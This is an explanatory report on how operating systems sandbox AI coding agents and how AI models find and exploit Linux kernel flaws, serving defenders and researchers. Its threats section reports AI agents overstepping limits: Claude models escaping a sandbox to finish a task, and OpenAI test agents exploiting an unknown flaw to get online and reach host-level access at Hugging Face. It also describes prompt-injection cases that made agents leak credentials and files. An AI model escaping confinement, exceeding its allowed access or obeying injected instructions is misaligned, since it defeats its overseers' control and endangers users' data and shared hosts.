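# How AI-assisted vulnerability discovery affects operating-system isolation for software agents

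## How does an operating system confine a software agent?

A software agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a goal by acting on a computer. It reads files, writes code, runs commands, checks the results and picks the next step. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on developers' laptops and on rented servers. An agent on a laptop starts out with all of its user's permissions, so it can read the user's private keys and delete the user's folders. Developers therefore run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. The operating system, in particular its kernel, usually enforces those limits.

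The kernel is the core of an operating system. It runs with full privilege, allocates memory and processor time, operates the disks and network cards, and enforces the limits on every other program. An ordinary program cannot operate these devices directly, so to open a file or send data it makes a system call, a request to the kernel. The processor switches to the kernel's code, and the kernel checks whether the request is allowed, then either carries it out or returns an error. Linux offers more than three hundred system calls, and almost everything an agent does outside its own memory goes through them.

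The kernel's oldest check is based on user accounts. Each running program, or process, has a user account number, and each file has an owner and a set of permissions. Account number 0 is root, the administrator. On traditional Unix systems, root's processes bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, while other users' processes are subject to all of them, according to the Linux man-pages entry *capabilities(7)*. Accounts protect one person's files from other people, but they do little to restrict an agent that runs under its user's own account. Linux has finer-grained tools for that, all of them older than today's coding agents.

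### The Linux isolation tools

Namespaces control what a process can name by wrapping a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. A mount namespace gives a process its own tree of files, a PID namespace its own list of processes, a network namespace its own network devices and ports, and a user namespace its own user and group IDs. The other four cover the machine's name, its clocks, certain message queues and the root directory for control groups. A process cannot open a file by a path that does not exist in its mount namespace, but it can still make the same system calls to the same kernel.

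Since Linux 3.8, a process has been able to create a user namespace without any privilege and act as root inside it. For example, a command run in the sandbox of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, sees that it has user ID 0, which is root's, as Cursor's *Terminal* explains. On the host, it is still an ordinary user's process. User namespaces let people build sandboxes without an administrator, but they also let an ordinary process run kernel code that otherwise only root could trigger, such as the code for firewall rules. Ubuntu has restricted unprivileged user namespaces by default since version 24.04.

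Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes may use and how many processes it may start. An administrator sets the limits and the kernel enforces them, so a runaway build cannot bring down the machine. Cgroups do not restrict which files the group reads or where it sends them.

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided the power of root into separate units called capabilities, now about forty, which the kernel can grant or withhold individually. CAP_NET_ADMIN allows a process to change network settings, and CAP_SYS_MODULE allows it to load new code into the kernel. So many operations require CAP_SYS_ADMIN that the manual's advice to kernel developers calls it "the new root", and a sandbox that grants it grants most of the powers it was meant to withhold. Most everyday system calls require no capability.

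Seccomp filters restrict which system calls a process can make. The process gives the kernel a small filter program, which the kernel runs at every later call to decide whether to allow it. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that every process can make many calls it never needs, and that some of the code behind them has bugs. Blocking those calls shrinks the attack surface, which is all the code that an attacker in a given position can cause to run.

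A system call filter can check only the call's number and arguments. A file name is passed to the kernel as a memory address, which the filter cannot follow, so it can block a program from opening files but cannot distinguish one file from another. The Linux kernel documentation states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", and describes it as a component for sandbox developers to use.

Security modules add checks deeper in the kernel, at the points where it has already identified the file or connection a process is requesting. With AppArmor, an administrator writes a profile for each program. With Landlock, any process can restrict itself and its children without special rights. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, expects such sandboxes to reduce the effect of bugs and malicious behaviour in "user space applications", meaning programs outside the kernel. That aim does not cover bugs in the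 kernel itself. Landlock can also limit network connections by port, and the Linux kernel documentation uses port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic, as its example. Since nearly every website uses port 443, agent products that allow only some sites have to add a proxy, a relay program that checks each destination.

### A package installation in a container

A container is a group of processes that has its own view of the system but shares the host's kernel. The Linux kernel has no single container feature, so software such as Docker builds containers from the tools above: namespaces, a cgroup, a short list of capabilities, a seccomp filter and often an AppArmor profile.

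Suppose such a container also has Landlock rules and a network proxy, and the agent inside it has to add a library to a project. The agent runs a package installer, which downloads code from a public registry and may run setup scripts that strangers wrote. The layers handle the installer's requests roughly as follows.

1. The installer starts a dozen helper processes. The kernel counts them against the cgroup's limit and lets them run.
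2. The installer opens its configuration file. The mount namespace determines which file that is, namely the container's own copy. The developer's SSH keys, which sit elsewhere on the host, have no path here.
3. The installer connects to the registry. The only way out of the network namespace leads to the proxy, which has the registry on its list.
4. A setup script tries to add a line to the shell's startup file. Ordinary permissions would allow this, because the agent's account owns the file, but the Landlock rules allow writing only in the project and temporary folders.
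5. The script tries to change the container's network settings. The kernel looks for CAP_NET_ADMIN, does not find it and returns an error.
6. The script calls on the kernel's store of cryptographic keys, which an installer has no need for. The seccomp filter refuses before any of the key-store code runs.

The seccomp filter runs first on each of these requests, and in the first five cases it lets the calls through to the later checks.

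### Why a kernel flaw can defeat every layer

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make software do what it should forbid, and an exploit is a working program that uses such a flaw. Local privilege escalation means using a flaw to go from an ordinary account on a machine to root. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about or have not fixed. A known flaw, or n-day, is public and usually fixed by the maintainers, but remains on machines that nobody has updated. Most public flaws have an entry in a shared catalogue under a CVE number, such as CVE-2026-31431. An entry does not show that anyone can gain root with the flaw, and many listed flaws can only crash a program.

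A call that the container permits may lead to kernel code with a mistake in it, and the setup script may send exactly the data that triggers the mistake. This is a reachable flaw, one that a program inside the given sandbox can trigger. The filter passes the call, the capability check does not apply, and Landlock allows the file access. These layers check whether the script may make the request, but not whether the kernel carries it out correctly.

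Some flaws let the script overwrite kernel memory, which holds each process's account number, capabilities, namespaces and filters. By rewriting these records, the script can make itself root outside the container. Other flaws let it alter data that the kernel shares between containers, without changing those records. In July 2026, Red Hat ran an exploit of this kind in a sandbox with Landlock, a seccomp filter and a network proxy enabled. A second container on the same machine then read the file that the exploit had altered.

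In an article for CNCF, the foundation behind the container manager Kubernetes, a writer from Edera, which sells isolation software, argues that many monitoring tools also depend on the shared kernel. One exploit could therefore breach every container on a machine and keep those tools from detecting the break-in. Edera profits from this conclusion, but the dependence is real. Red Hat also considers it possible that a kernel exploit could alter the sandbox's own supervisor, though its test did not try this.

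The layers still matter for kernel flaws because they determine which flaws an agent can reach. The setup script above can't exploit a mistake in the key-store code because its calls never reach that code. Good filters can block an agent's access to a large part of the kernel, but they don't protect against mistakes in the rest, and an agent that compiles code, installs packages and runs tests needs a good deal of the kernel.

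### Putting a second kernel in between

The alternative is to give the agent a different kernel to talk to.

| Environment | Kernel that receives the agent's system calls | What an attacker meets after breaking that kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | Nothing further on that machine |
| gVisor | gVisor's own, which runs as an ordinary program | The host's kernel, through a restricted set of calls |
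| Virtual machine | A guest kernel inside the machine | The virtualization software and its simulated devices |
| MicroVM | A guest kernel inside the machine | The same, with far fewer simulated devices |

gVisor is an "application kernel": it intercepts the agent's system calls and handles them itself, and it turns to the host only for what it cannot do alone. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which hardware features and supporting software separate from the host. Root inside it is root over the simulated computer only. To go further, an attacker needs another flaw, this time in the virtualization layer. On Linux that layer lies partly in the host's kernel, but it is a much narrower target than the full range of system calls.

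Virtual machines used to start slowly and use a lot of memory. MicroVMs reduce both problems by leaving out most of the simulated hardware. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* gives figures from Firecracker, a project from Amazon's cloud business: a start in under 125 milliseconds, less than 5 MiB of extra memory, and up to 150 new machines per second on one host. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside lightweight virtual machines, so developers can keep their usual tools. A virtual machine's separate kernel does not stop data from leaving by a permitted route. In Red Hat's test, the virtual machine contained the kernel exploit but did not stop a simple leak over the network.

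macOS and Windows have their own counterparts. On macOS the main one is Seatbelt, which applies a profile of rules to a command and everything the command starts. Apple introduced it in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, yet Chrome still depends on it, as Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, point out. Windows has AppContainer, for apps that know in advance what they need, integrity levels, which stop less trusted programs from writing to more trusted files, and Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why none of them suited a coding agent. OpenAI's engineers instead combined restricted access tokens, separate local accounts and firewall rules. Except for the virtual machine, all of these again rely on the kernel that the user's other programs share.

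### What coding agents rely on

Vendors first tried to keep agents safe by asking the user to approve each risky action, but people stopped reading the prompts. Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and an operating-system sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

On Linux, Claude Code builds that sandbox with bubblewrap, an open-source program that sets up namespaces without root. Commands run in a network namespace with no direct connection and reach the internet through a proxy, which checks host names against a list. An optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt. Anthropic's October 2026 documentation describes the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary" and lists several gaps. The sandbox is off by default,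 and it covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file tools. Sandboxed commands can by default read most of the computer, including credential files. If a required package is missing, commands run without a sandbox unless the user has changed a setting.

Codex uses a sandbox built on bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, and on Seatbelt on macOS. In the default mode, the sandbox is on, blocks network access and limits writing to the project and temporary folders. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, package managers and test runners that the agent starts inherit the same limits. The sandbox may fail inside a Docker container, because Docker can block the operations that bubblewrap needs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends making the container the boundary in that case and switching the inner sandbox off, which leaves only the container's kernel-enforced limits.

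Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp directly, inside a user namespace, with bubblewrap as a fallback. Network access is off by default. If the kernel is too old, the agent asks for approval instead. On Windows, Cursor and Claude Code both run their Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux in a lightweight virtual machine.

On a Linux laptop, the host's kernel enforces the limits of all three products. The same vendors often choose stronger separation elsewhere. Anthropic uses gVisor to isolate the code that its claude.ai chat service executes. Its Cowork agent, which is meant for office workers who may be unable to judge a shell command, runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. In its guide to sandbox environments, Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run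 agent workloads in isolated compute, such as virtual machines.

### Four threats

How much a kernel flaw matters depends on what the code in the sandbox is trying to do. The most common problem is an agent that makes mistakes. Betts and colleagues mention deleted databases, broken code and leaked secrets. An agent that has misread its task does not look for kernel flaws, so ordinary namespaces and file rules confine it well, provided the user has not given it access to the database.

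An agent may also act on hostile text, such as instructions hidden in a web page or a code repository, which is called prompt injection. In February 2026, as an exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that told Claude to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. File and network rules can stop this without a stronger kernel boundary, but they have to be the right rules. In another case, an outside researcher showed that planted instructions could make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own service address, which the proxy had to permit. Kernel flaws matter when the hostile text includes a ready-made exploit, and the machines at risk are then those with old, known flaws.

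A cyber-capable agent that tries to escape can look for flaws itself. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that agents in its security tests, which ran in containers without public internet access, had discovered an unknown vulnerability in an internal package service and used it to get online. According to Cloud Native Now's account of the report, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype running without the usual safeguards. The agents exploited a neighbouring service rather than the kernel, but the incident shows that an agent can find and use a zero-day against its own confinement. For an agent with that skill, every reachable kernel flaw is another possible way to escape.

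The last threat is an outsider who attacks a shared host. On a server that runs many customers' containers, an attacker can rent or take over one container and use it to attack the others. Hugging Face faced something close to this when OpenAI's escaped agents reached its systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from a single group of containers to host-level access on several clusters, collecting credentials on the way. A kernel flaw would offer a more direct route, because every container on the machine depends on the same kernel. OpenAI advises separate environments for users who must not share data, and Anthropic says that protecting customers from one another is a main concern in the design of claude.ai.

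## How do AI models find kernel vulnerabilities, and how does this differ from older methods?

Someone has to find a kernel flaw before anyone can use it to escape a sandbox. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, nearly all of it in C, which does not stop a program from accessing memory outside what it has reserved. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 140 research efforts and working systems, attributes roughly 70% of serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs to memory errors. Two kinds of memory error matter most here. In an out-of-bounds access, the kernel reads or writes past the end of a buffer, the block of memory reserved for some piece of data. In a use-after-free, the kernel keeps using a block after releasing it, when it may already hold other data.

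### Reading the code

The oldest method is the manual audit, in which an expert reads the code and looks for mistakes. A good auditor knows what a function is for and who can call it, so they can spot a missing check that no tool has a rule for. But the kernel has far more code than experts can read, and *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) points out that few of them review it for timing errors.

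Static analysers automate part of the work of reading code. They examine code without running it and report places that match a rule. Kernel developers use Sparse to check types, Smatch to look for problems such as integer overflows and memory leaks, and Coccinelle to search for patterns that a developer has specified. These tools can cover code that seldom runs, such as the driver for a rare device, but they miss flaws that nobody has written a rule for.

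They also produce many false reports. An analyser often cannot work out which values can occur together, so it treats impossible combinations as possible. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Testing Guide* warns developers to evaluate the results carefully before trying to fix anything. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) found, by manually checking samples, that more than 90% of popular tools' reports of use-after-free flaws in large programs such as the Linux kernel can be false. A scan of the whole kernel can yield tens of thousands of candidates, far more than maintainers have time to read.

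One early use of language models was to sort these reports. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* describes using a model to judge whether the program could follow the path in each report. This method removed 72% to 96% of the false reports. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*, Li and Pei (2025) used a model to check static-analysis reports on the kernel. This raised the share of correct reports from 10% to 72% and uncovered four previously unreported flaws. In both projects, the older tool still determined which code the model examined.

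### Running the code

A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program with semi-random input and checks for failures. The standard fuzzer for Linux is syzkaller, which Google has run on the kernel since 2016. Its inputs are short programs made of system calls. According to its documentation, a manager process starts several virtual machines and restarts them when necessary, while a fuzzer inside them generates and mutates the inputs. Syzkaller is coverage-guided, which means it records which kernel code each input reaches and saves any input that reaches new code as a starting point for further mutations. Syzbot, the Google service that runs syzkaller continuously, has reported tens of thousands of bugs.

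This kind of search does poorly when the kernel has to be in a particular state before the faulty code will run, because the fuzzer must find the right calls in the right order. Syzkaller also needs a description of each system call, which experts traditionally wrote by hand. Many drivers need a device that the test machine lacks. *A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* (2025) also notes that the kernel's coverage tool cannot monitor drivers that start before the kernel is fully running, or code that handles interrupts, the signals that devices send to get the processor's attention.

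A fuzzer needs a sign that an input has caused an error, but a kernel may keep running without any visible problem after writing past the end of a buffer. Developers therefore fuzz a special build of the kernel that contains a detector. The main detector is KASAN, the Kernel Address Sanitizer, which records which memory is valid, checks accesses against that record, and reports an out-of-bounds access or use-after-free when it occurs. These checks slow the kernel considerably and use a lot of memory, so the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)* recommends the detector's most general version for debugging.

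KASAN can only detect errors in code that runs, so it depends on the fuzzer to reach that code. The first symptom can also seem less serious than the underlying bug. Bai and colleagues analysed 6,946 syzbot bugs that developers had fixed. About a quarter of the reports showed a mild symptom, such as a warning or a hang, and for 10.8% of these mild reports, the fix changed code that affects memory safety.

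### Races and logic errors

A race is an error that depends on the order in which two threads run. A thread is a sequence of instructions, and the kernel runs many at once on different processors. For example, one thread may release an object just before another uses it. If the second thread uses the object a few microseconds earlier, nothing goes wrong. The same input can therefore succeed thousands of times and then crash the machine.

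*Concurrency Fuzzing of the Linux Kernel with eBPF* (Xu, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the JFS file system, where a fix for a use-after-free had left a related race in place. The researchers ran the same sequence of system calls 10,000 times under the kernel's normal scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, and never triggered the error. With their own scheduler, which deliberately varied the order, they triggered it in fewer than ten runs.

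Coverage gives a fuzzer little help in finding races. Both threads may run code that earlier inputs have already reached, so only the order is new, and ordinary coverage does not record order. Researchers have devised measures that do, but Xu and colleagues say that developers still often use ordinary fuzzers because the specialised ones are slow or hard to maintain. By their count, only about 10% of the bugs that syzkaller has found involve concurrency. The share among all kernel bugs could be higher, since syzkaller is worse at finding concurrency bugs than other kinds.

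The kernel also has a race detector, KCSAN, which pauses a thread during a memory access and checks whether another thread touches the same address. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer (KCSAN)* (2019), the tool samples accesses, so it can miss races, although it is designed not to report false ones. It also misses timing errors that never appear as conflicting memory accesses. Developers may also be unable to repeat a crash. Bai and colleagues found that 44.7% of concurrency bugs had no reproducer (a program that triggers the bug again), compared with 22.4% of other bugs.

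Logic errors are hard to detect for a different reason. The kernel runs without any memory error, but its code allows something it should forbid. If a developer forgot to check whether a process may change a setting, an unauthorised change succeeds, KASAN reports nothing, and the fuzzer records a normal result. A tool could detect the error only by checking the kernel's behaviour against the intended rule, and many of the kernel's rules exist only as conventions among its developers.

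### How the AI workflow works

A language model can read code and comments together and infer what the code is supposed to do. An agent built on such a model can also write and run tests. Bajaj and colleagues, who used agents on the Linux kernel, Apple's kernel, Windows drivers and other software, describe a workflow that combines the two abilities, outlined below for a kernel search.

The kernel's source code is too large for a model to read at once, so people or a script first divide the search into tasks. A task may cover a single file, or one type of flaw in one part of the kernel. For Apple's kernel, the researchers paired every module they wanted to examine with every type of flaw on their list. The agent can still open other files when it needs them.

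The agent then reads its piece and forms a hypothesis, for example that one function can release an object while another still holds a reference to it. To test this, it writes a small program meant to trigger the error and runs it on a kernel with a detector, usually in a virtual machine. If nothing happens, the agent can study the result and revise the program.

Hypotheses that fail the test are either sent back for more evidence or discarded. When the researchers could not easily run the target, as with Windows drivers, they used symbolic execution, which determines mathematically whether any input could lead to the suspected error. Most of the agents' hypotheses about those drivers were false, and a person still had to sort through what remained.

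Finally, the workflow has to merge duplicate crash reports, because one bug can crash the kernel in several places. Software can group crashes by their titles or by the functions that were running when the kernel crashed, but Bai and colleagues report that this both splits single bugs and lumps separate ones together. These errors inflate the bug count and can hide real flaws.

The checking tools all existed already. The model adds a reason to look in a particular place and a test made for that place. For example, Bajaj and colleagues found a memory error in Apple's kernel. According to a comment, the code should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the comparison below the comment was reversed. Someone reading the comment and the code together could see the mistake, whereas a fuzzer would have needed a purpose-built test program to trigger it. The error remained in macOS from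 September 2023 to March 2026, and any unprivileged program could trigger it.

### Why a detector makes the reports credible

Models can write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. A KASAN report is stronger evidence because it records an invalid memory access that the kernel performed during a test, and a maintainer can often reproduce the error by running the same test. Developers can therefore take a large batch of confirmed memory errors seriously even if the agent also produced thousands of bad guesses.

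The confirmation shows only that the error occurs under the conditions of the test, which may include root privileges or an unusual kernel configuration. A program in a sandbox may be unable to trigger the error, and an attacker may be unable to do more with it than crash the machine.

Even a working demonstration may be weak evidence that a reported logic error is real. In a study of web applications by Bajaj and colleagues, agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 programs and ran a demonstration of each. Agents kept half of the reports after a second round of checking, but many of those still turned out to be false. One agent reported that a user could reach another user's data through a third-party service, but the application's rules gave both users access to the same data, so there was no violation.

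The same difficulty arises in the kernel when an agent reports that a process should not have been able to read a file or change a setting. Agents can write custom checks for the intended behaviour, which Bajaj and colleagues consider promising, but an agent that has misunderstood the rule will probably repeat the mistake in its check. AI searches that rely on KASAN are therefore likely to find many more memory errors than logic errors, whatever the true proportions in the kernel.

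### Three searches from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan did one of the first well-documented searches, using OpenAI's o3 model without an agent. He searched ksmbd, the kernel's server for a common file-sharing protocol. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how he began with a use-after-free that he had already found by hand. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code and ran the same request 100 times. Heelan counts 8 runs that found the flaw, 66 that reported no bug, and 28 false reports, which add up to 102 rather than 100. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

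Heelan then ran o3 another 100 times on about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands the server handles. It found the original flaw in only one of those runs. In the other reports, he found a flaw he had not known about, now CVE-2025-37899. When one connection logs a user off, the server releases the user's record even though a second connection may still be using it. Reading the report of this flaw, Heelan realised that his planned fix for the first one was insufficient because it did not account for a second connection. He estimated the ratio of useful results to noise at about 1 to 50.

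o3 relied heavily on Heelan, who chose the server, selected the code, told the model to look for use-after-free flaws and explained how the server worked. The model had no tools in this experiment and could not run anything to test its answers, so Heelan had to judge the reports himself. It found a real race condition in the kernel by reasoning about the code, but few people would read fifty reports to find one.

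Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the model much less direction in early 2026. He used Claude Code with the Claude Opus 4.6 model and a short script, which Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) reproduces in simplified form. Through the script, he told the agent that it was taking part in a security competition, suggested a file from the kernel's source to look at, and asked for the most serious vulnerability. He repeated this for each file in the source, and changing the file kept the agent from reporting the same flaw repeatedly. He did not need to choose a subsystem or a type of flaw.

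One result was an out-of-bounds write in the kernel's server for NFS, another file-sharing protocol. An attacker could use the network to make the server write a reply of up to 1,056 bytes into a 112-byte buffer. To find the error, the agent had to understand how requests from two separate clients affect each other. The change that introduced the error dates from September 2003, about 22 and a half years earlier, which news reports rounded to 23. The maintainers had fixed it by April 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026).

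Lynch found five kernel flaws that Carlini had reported or fixed. Three were in the two file-sharing servers. The other two were in io_uring and futex, which matter more for a confined agent because local programs use them directly through system calls. Carlini also had several hundred crashes that he had not had time to check, and he did not want to send the maintainers unverified reports. People had therefore moved from directing the search to checking its output. Neither account gives a rate of false reports, so the script's accuracy cannot be compared with Heelan's 1 to 50. The choice of model mattered. When Carlini repeated the search with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both less than a year old, they found only a small fraction of the flaws.

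Bajaj and colleagues combined agents with fuzzing and KASAN. They too used Claude Opus 4.6 for the Linux kernel, although stronger models such as Claude Fable 5 existed when they wrote their paper. They report about 200 unique crashes and more than 20 bugs with CVE numbers, and they were still disclosing the rest. There may be fewer than 200 separate flaws, because duplicate crashes are hard to merge.

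One of the bugs, CVE-2026-31419, was a race condition in the code that lets several network cards act as one. If someone added a card while the kernel was sending certain traffic, the kernel could use a packet's memory after releasing it. The flaw survived from January 2022 to March 2026 despite continuous fuzzing and code review. The fuzzer Syzkaller was unlikely to keep trying the right combination because the sending code and the configuration code each looked fully explored. The agent identified related functions in both and directed the fuzzer to concentrate on them. The fuzzer eventually triggered the race, which was fixed with a one-line change.

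The fuzzer's crash report did not show the cause and came without a reliable reproducer. The agent proposed the race as an explanation and, after many failed attempts over several hours, wrote a program that confirmed it, without human help. It did need help to turn the flaw into an exploit. It was stuck on one obstacle for two days until a human expert found a way past it, and the researchers guided it through other difficult steps. The exploit won $10,000 from kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for kernel exploits.

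In Bajaj and colleagues' experiment with Opus 4.6, complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still required human expertise at critical points. Their general conclusion that such flaws require human expertise was already out of date, since Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview autonomously exploited subtle race conditions on Linux.

### Do written instructions help?

Many developers give coding agents "skills", files of written instructions for a particular task. In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026) tested how well public security skills guide agents to real kernel flaws. They collected 12,402 skills and selected 37 that followed different procedures. They ran each selected skill in Claude Code with each of four models on 100 Linux flaws, for 14,800 runs in total.

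The flaws came from June 2026 CVE entries, ten from each of ten common classes. In each run, the agent received the kernel source from just before the fix and the names of the files that the fix changed. It had no access to the internet or the project's history. A run was fully correct if the agent identified the right function, the responsible statement and the class of flaw.

Only 11.1% of runs met all three conditions. The agent found the right function in 24.4% of runs and met none of the three conditions in 71.2%. Results varied greatly by class.

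| Class of flaw | Fully correct runs |
|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write | 39.5% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 29.2% |
| Use of a null pointer | 14.5% |
| Use-after-free | 11.6% |
| Each of the other six classes, including races and locking errors | Under 5% |

The evidence of an out-of-bounds write is often in one place, where the code compares, or fails to compare, a length with the size of a buffer. But to find a locking error, the agent has to connect operations in different functions. It found the right function in 8.7% of runs on locking errors and the responsible statement in 1.8%. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) found that agents have similar trouble with races when they try to reproduce known kernel flaws. Bajaj and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having a fuzzer search for the timing that triggers the race.

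DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, with 20.2% fully correct, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 with 12.8%. The tested version of the DeepSeek model came out in August 2026, after the flaws became public, so its training data may have included some of the fixes. These rates do not measure how often a full AI workflow would succeed. The agents were told which files were relevant, which made the task easier than an open search of the kernel. But they worked from source code without a detector to confirm their guesses, and a run that found a different real flaw would have counted as wrong.

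The study also has no runs without a skill, so it doesn't show whether using one is better than using none. The choice of skill did affect the results, with scores ranging from 3% to 15.75%. The better skills generally had the agent collect possible flaws broadly and then verify each one before reporting it.

Xue and colleagues next had another model rewrite five of the strongest skills based on their failures, and tested the old and new versions on 100 different kernel flaws. The share of fully correct runs rose from 6.05% with the old versions to 11.2% with the new ones. Four of the five original skills had scored at least 15% on the first set of flaws, so the success rate depends heavily on which flaws a test includes. Failures that the researchers attributed to the instructions fell from 8.67% of unsuccessful runs to 0.06%. Almost all the remaining failures came from how the model carried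 out the instructions, such as leaving relevant code unexamined or drawing a conclusion that the code did not support.

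## How many exploitable kernel flaws can AI find, and at what cost?

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published on 4 November, reports that the search found 948 local privilege escalation flaws. It cost $1.2 million, measured in the API credits that outside developers buy to use OpenAI's models. The searches described above were much smaller. By InfoQ's count, Carlini had five confirmed Linux flaws in April, and Bajaj and colleagues reported more than 20 with CVE numbers.

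### OpenAI's October 2026 search

OpenAI used a different kind of agent for each stage of the search. Scout agents first selected 5,034 sections of code to examine, totaling 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the kernel (Antipov, 2026, *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*). Analyst agents then read these sections and flagged 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours.

The system checked the candidates by writing test programs and running them in virtual machines with memory-error detectors. In 30 hours it reproduced 1,724 candidates. Some of the other 584 may also be real, because the system ran out of time or lacked the right conditions to confirm them.

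Exploit agents then tried to use the confirmed flaws to gain root on machines closer to the ones people use. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million*, these were virtual machines running a standard Linux distribution with its protections on. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, names two of these protections. KASLR loads the kernel at a random address each time the machine starts, so an attacker doesn't know where the kernel's code and data are. SMEP, a processor feature, stops the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory.

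The agents produced 1,169 programs that gained root and 291 demonstrations of information leaks, in which a program reads data it should not see. A leak does not itself give root access, but it can reveal the addresses that KASLR hides. OpenAI compared the root exploits and the fixes they required, merged the variants, and counted 948 distinct flaws. The system drafted a patch for each flaw, and people had to review each patch before it went to the kernel's maintainers.

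| Stage | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | |
| Reproduced in a test | 1,724 | 74.7% |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 | 67.8% |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 | 81.1% |

About 40% of the original candidates therefore proved to be distinct flaws with a working exploit. Heelan's ratio with o3 in 2025 was about 1 to 50, but o3 could not test its candidates, so the improvement comes partly from the testing stages.

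A root exploit is stronger evidence of an exploitable flaw than a KASAN report, which may come from a test run with root privileges. OpenAI's exploits started from an account with limited rights on a standard system and ended as root. Exploits also help maintainers decide what to fix first. InfoQ cites security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who notes that fuzzers find crashes without context and that the crashes can remain unresolved for months.

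Researchers can still credit an exploit to the wrong flaw. Antipov reports that in an early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks gained root through a different flaw from the one assigned, and the researchers then tightened their checks. If they had missed these cases, they could have marked harmless flaws as dangerous and counted a single dangerous one several times.

OpenAI also examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that the outside experts it consulted did not know. It has withheld the details. Defenders therefore cannot assume that a model only repeats attacks from its training data, or that blocking published techniques will stop it.

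The 948 flaws amount to about one for every 3,000 lines examined. That rate may not hold for the other 93% of the kernel, since the scouts chose the code that looked most promising. Another model or a second pass might also find more flaws in the 7% already examined.

### The cost of a root exploit

The October run cost $1,213,430 in total. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the cost as about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a similar search with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which found and exploited 166 distinct flaws for $513,690, or about $3,095 each. In October, OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many flaws, so the cost per flaw fell by 59% in three months.

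The model changed between the two runs, which could explain the lower cost. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the October model as GPT-6 Cyber, which is specialised for security work. But a better pipeline, a different choice of code to search, or different prices for the two models could also have lowered the cost. Maintainers had spent three months fixing kernel flaws, which should have made the October search harder, but new code may have introduced others.

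The larger budget alone probably does not explain the result. Searchers tend to find the easiest flaws first, so spending more on the same code with the same tools would normally raise the cost of each new flaw. OpenAI lists "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities" among its findings, and a cleaner comparison by Anthropic also suggests that the choice of model matters. Anthropic gave two models the same set of Firefox flaws and asked for working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 181 times.

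The $1,280 covers running the model at every stage, including failed attempts and draft patches. It excludes pay for the engineers who built the pipeline and the people who reviewed its results. An organisation starting from nothing would spend far more than $1,280 on its first exploit.

OpenAI compared its costs with past prizes at the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN. Antipov reports that 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million at those rates, or roughly $20,000 to $70,000 each. The model's work cost only about 2% to 6% of what organisers had paid for a comparable exploit. The comparison is imperfect, because no contest would buy 948 exploits and a prize has to cover more than the winner's costs.

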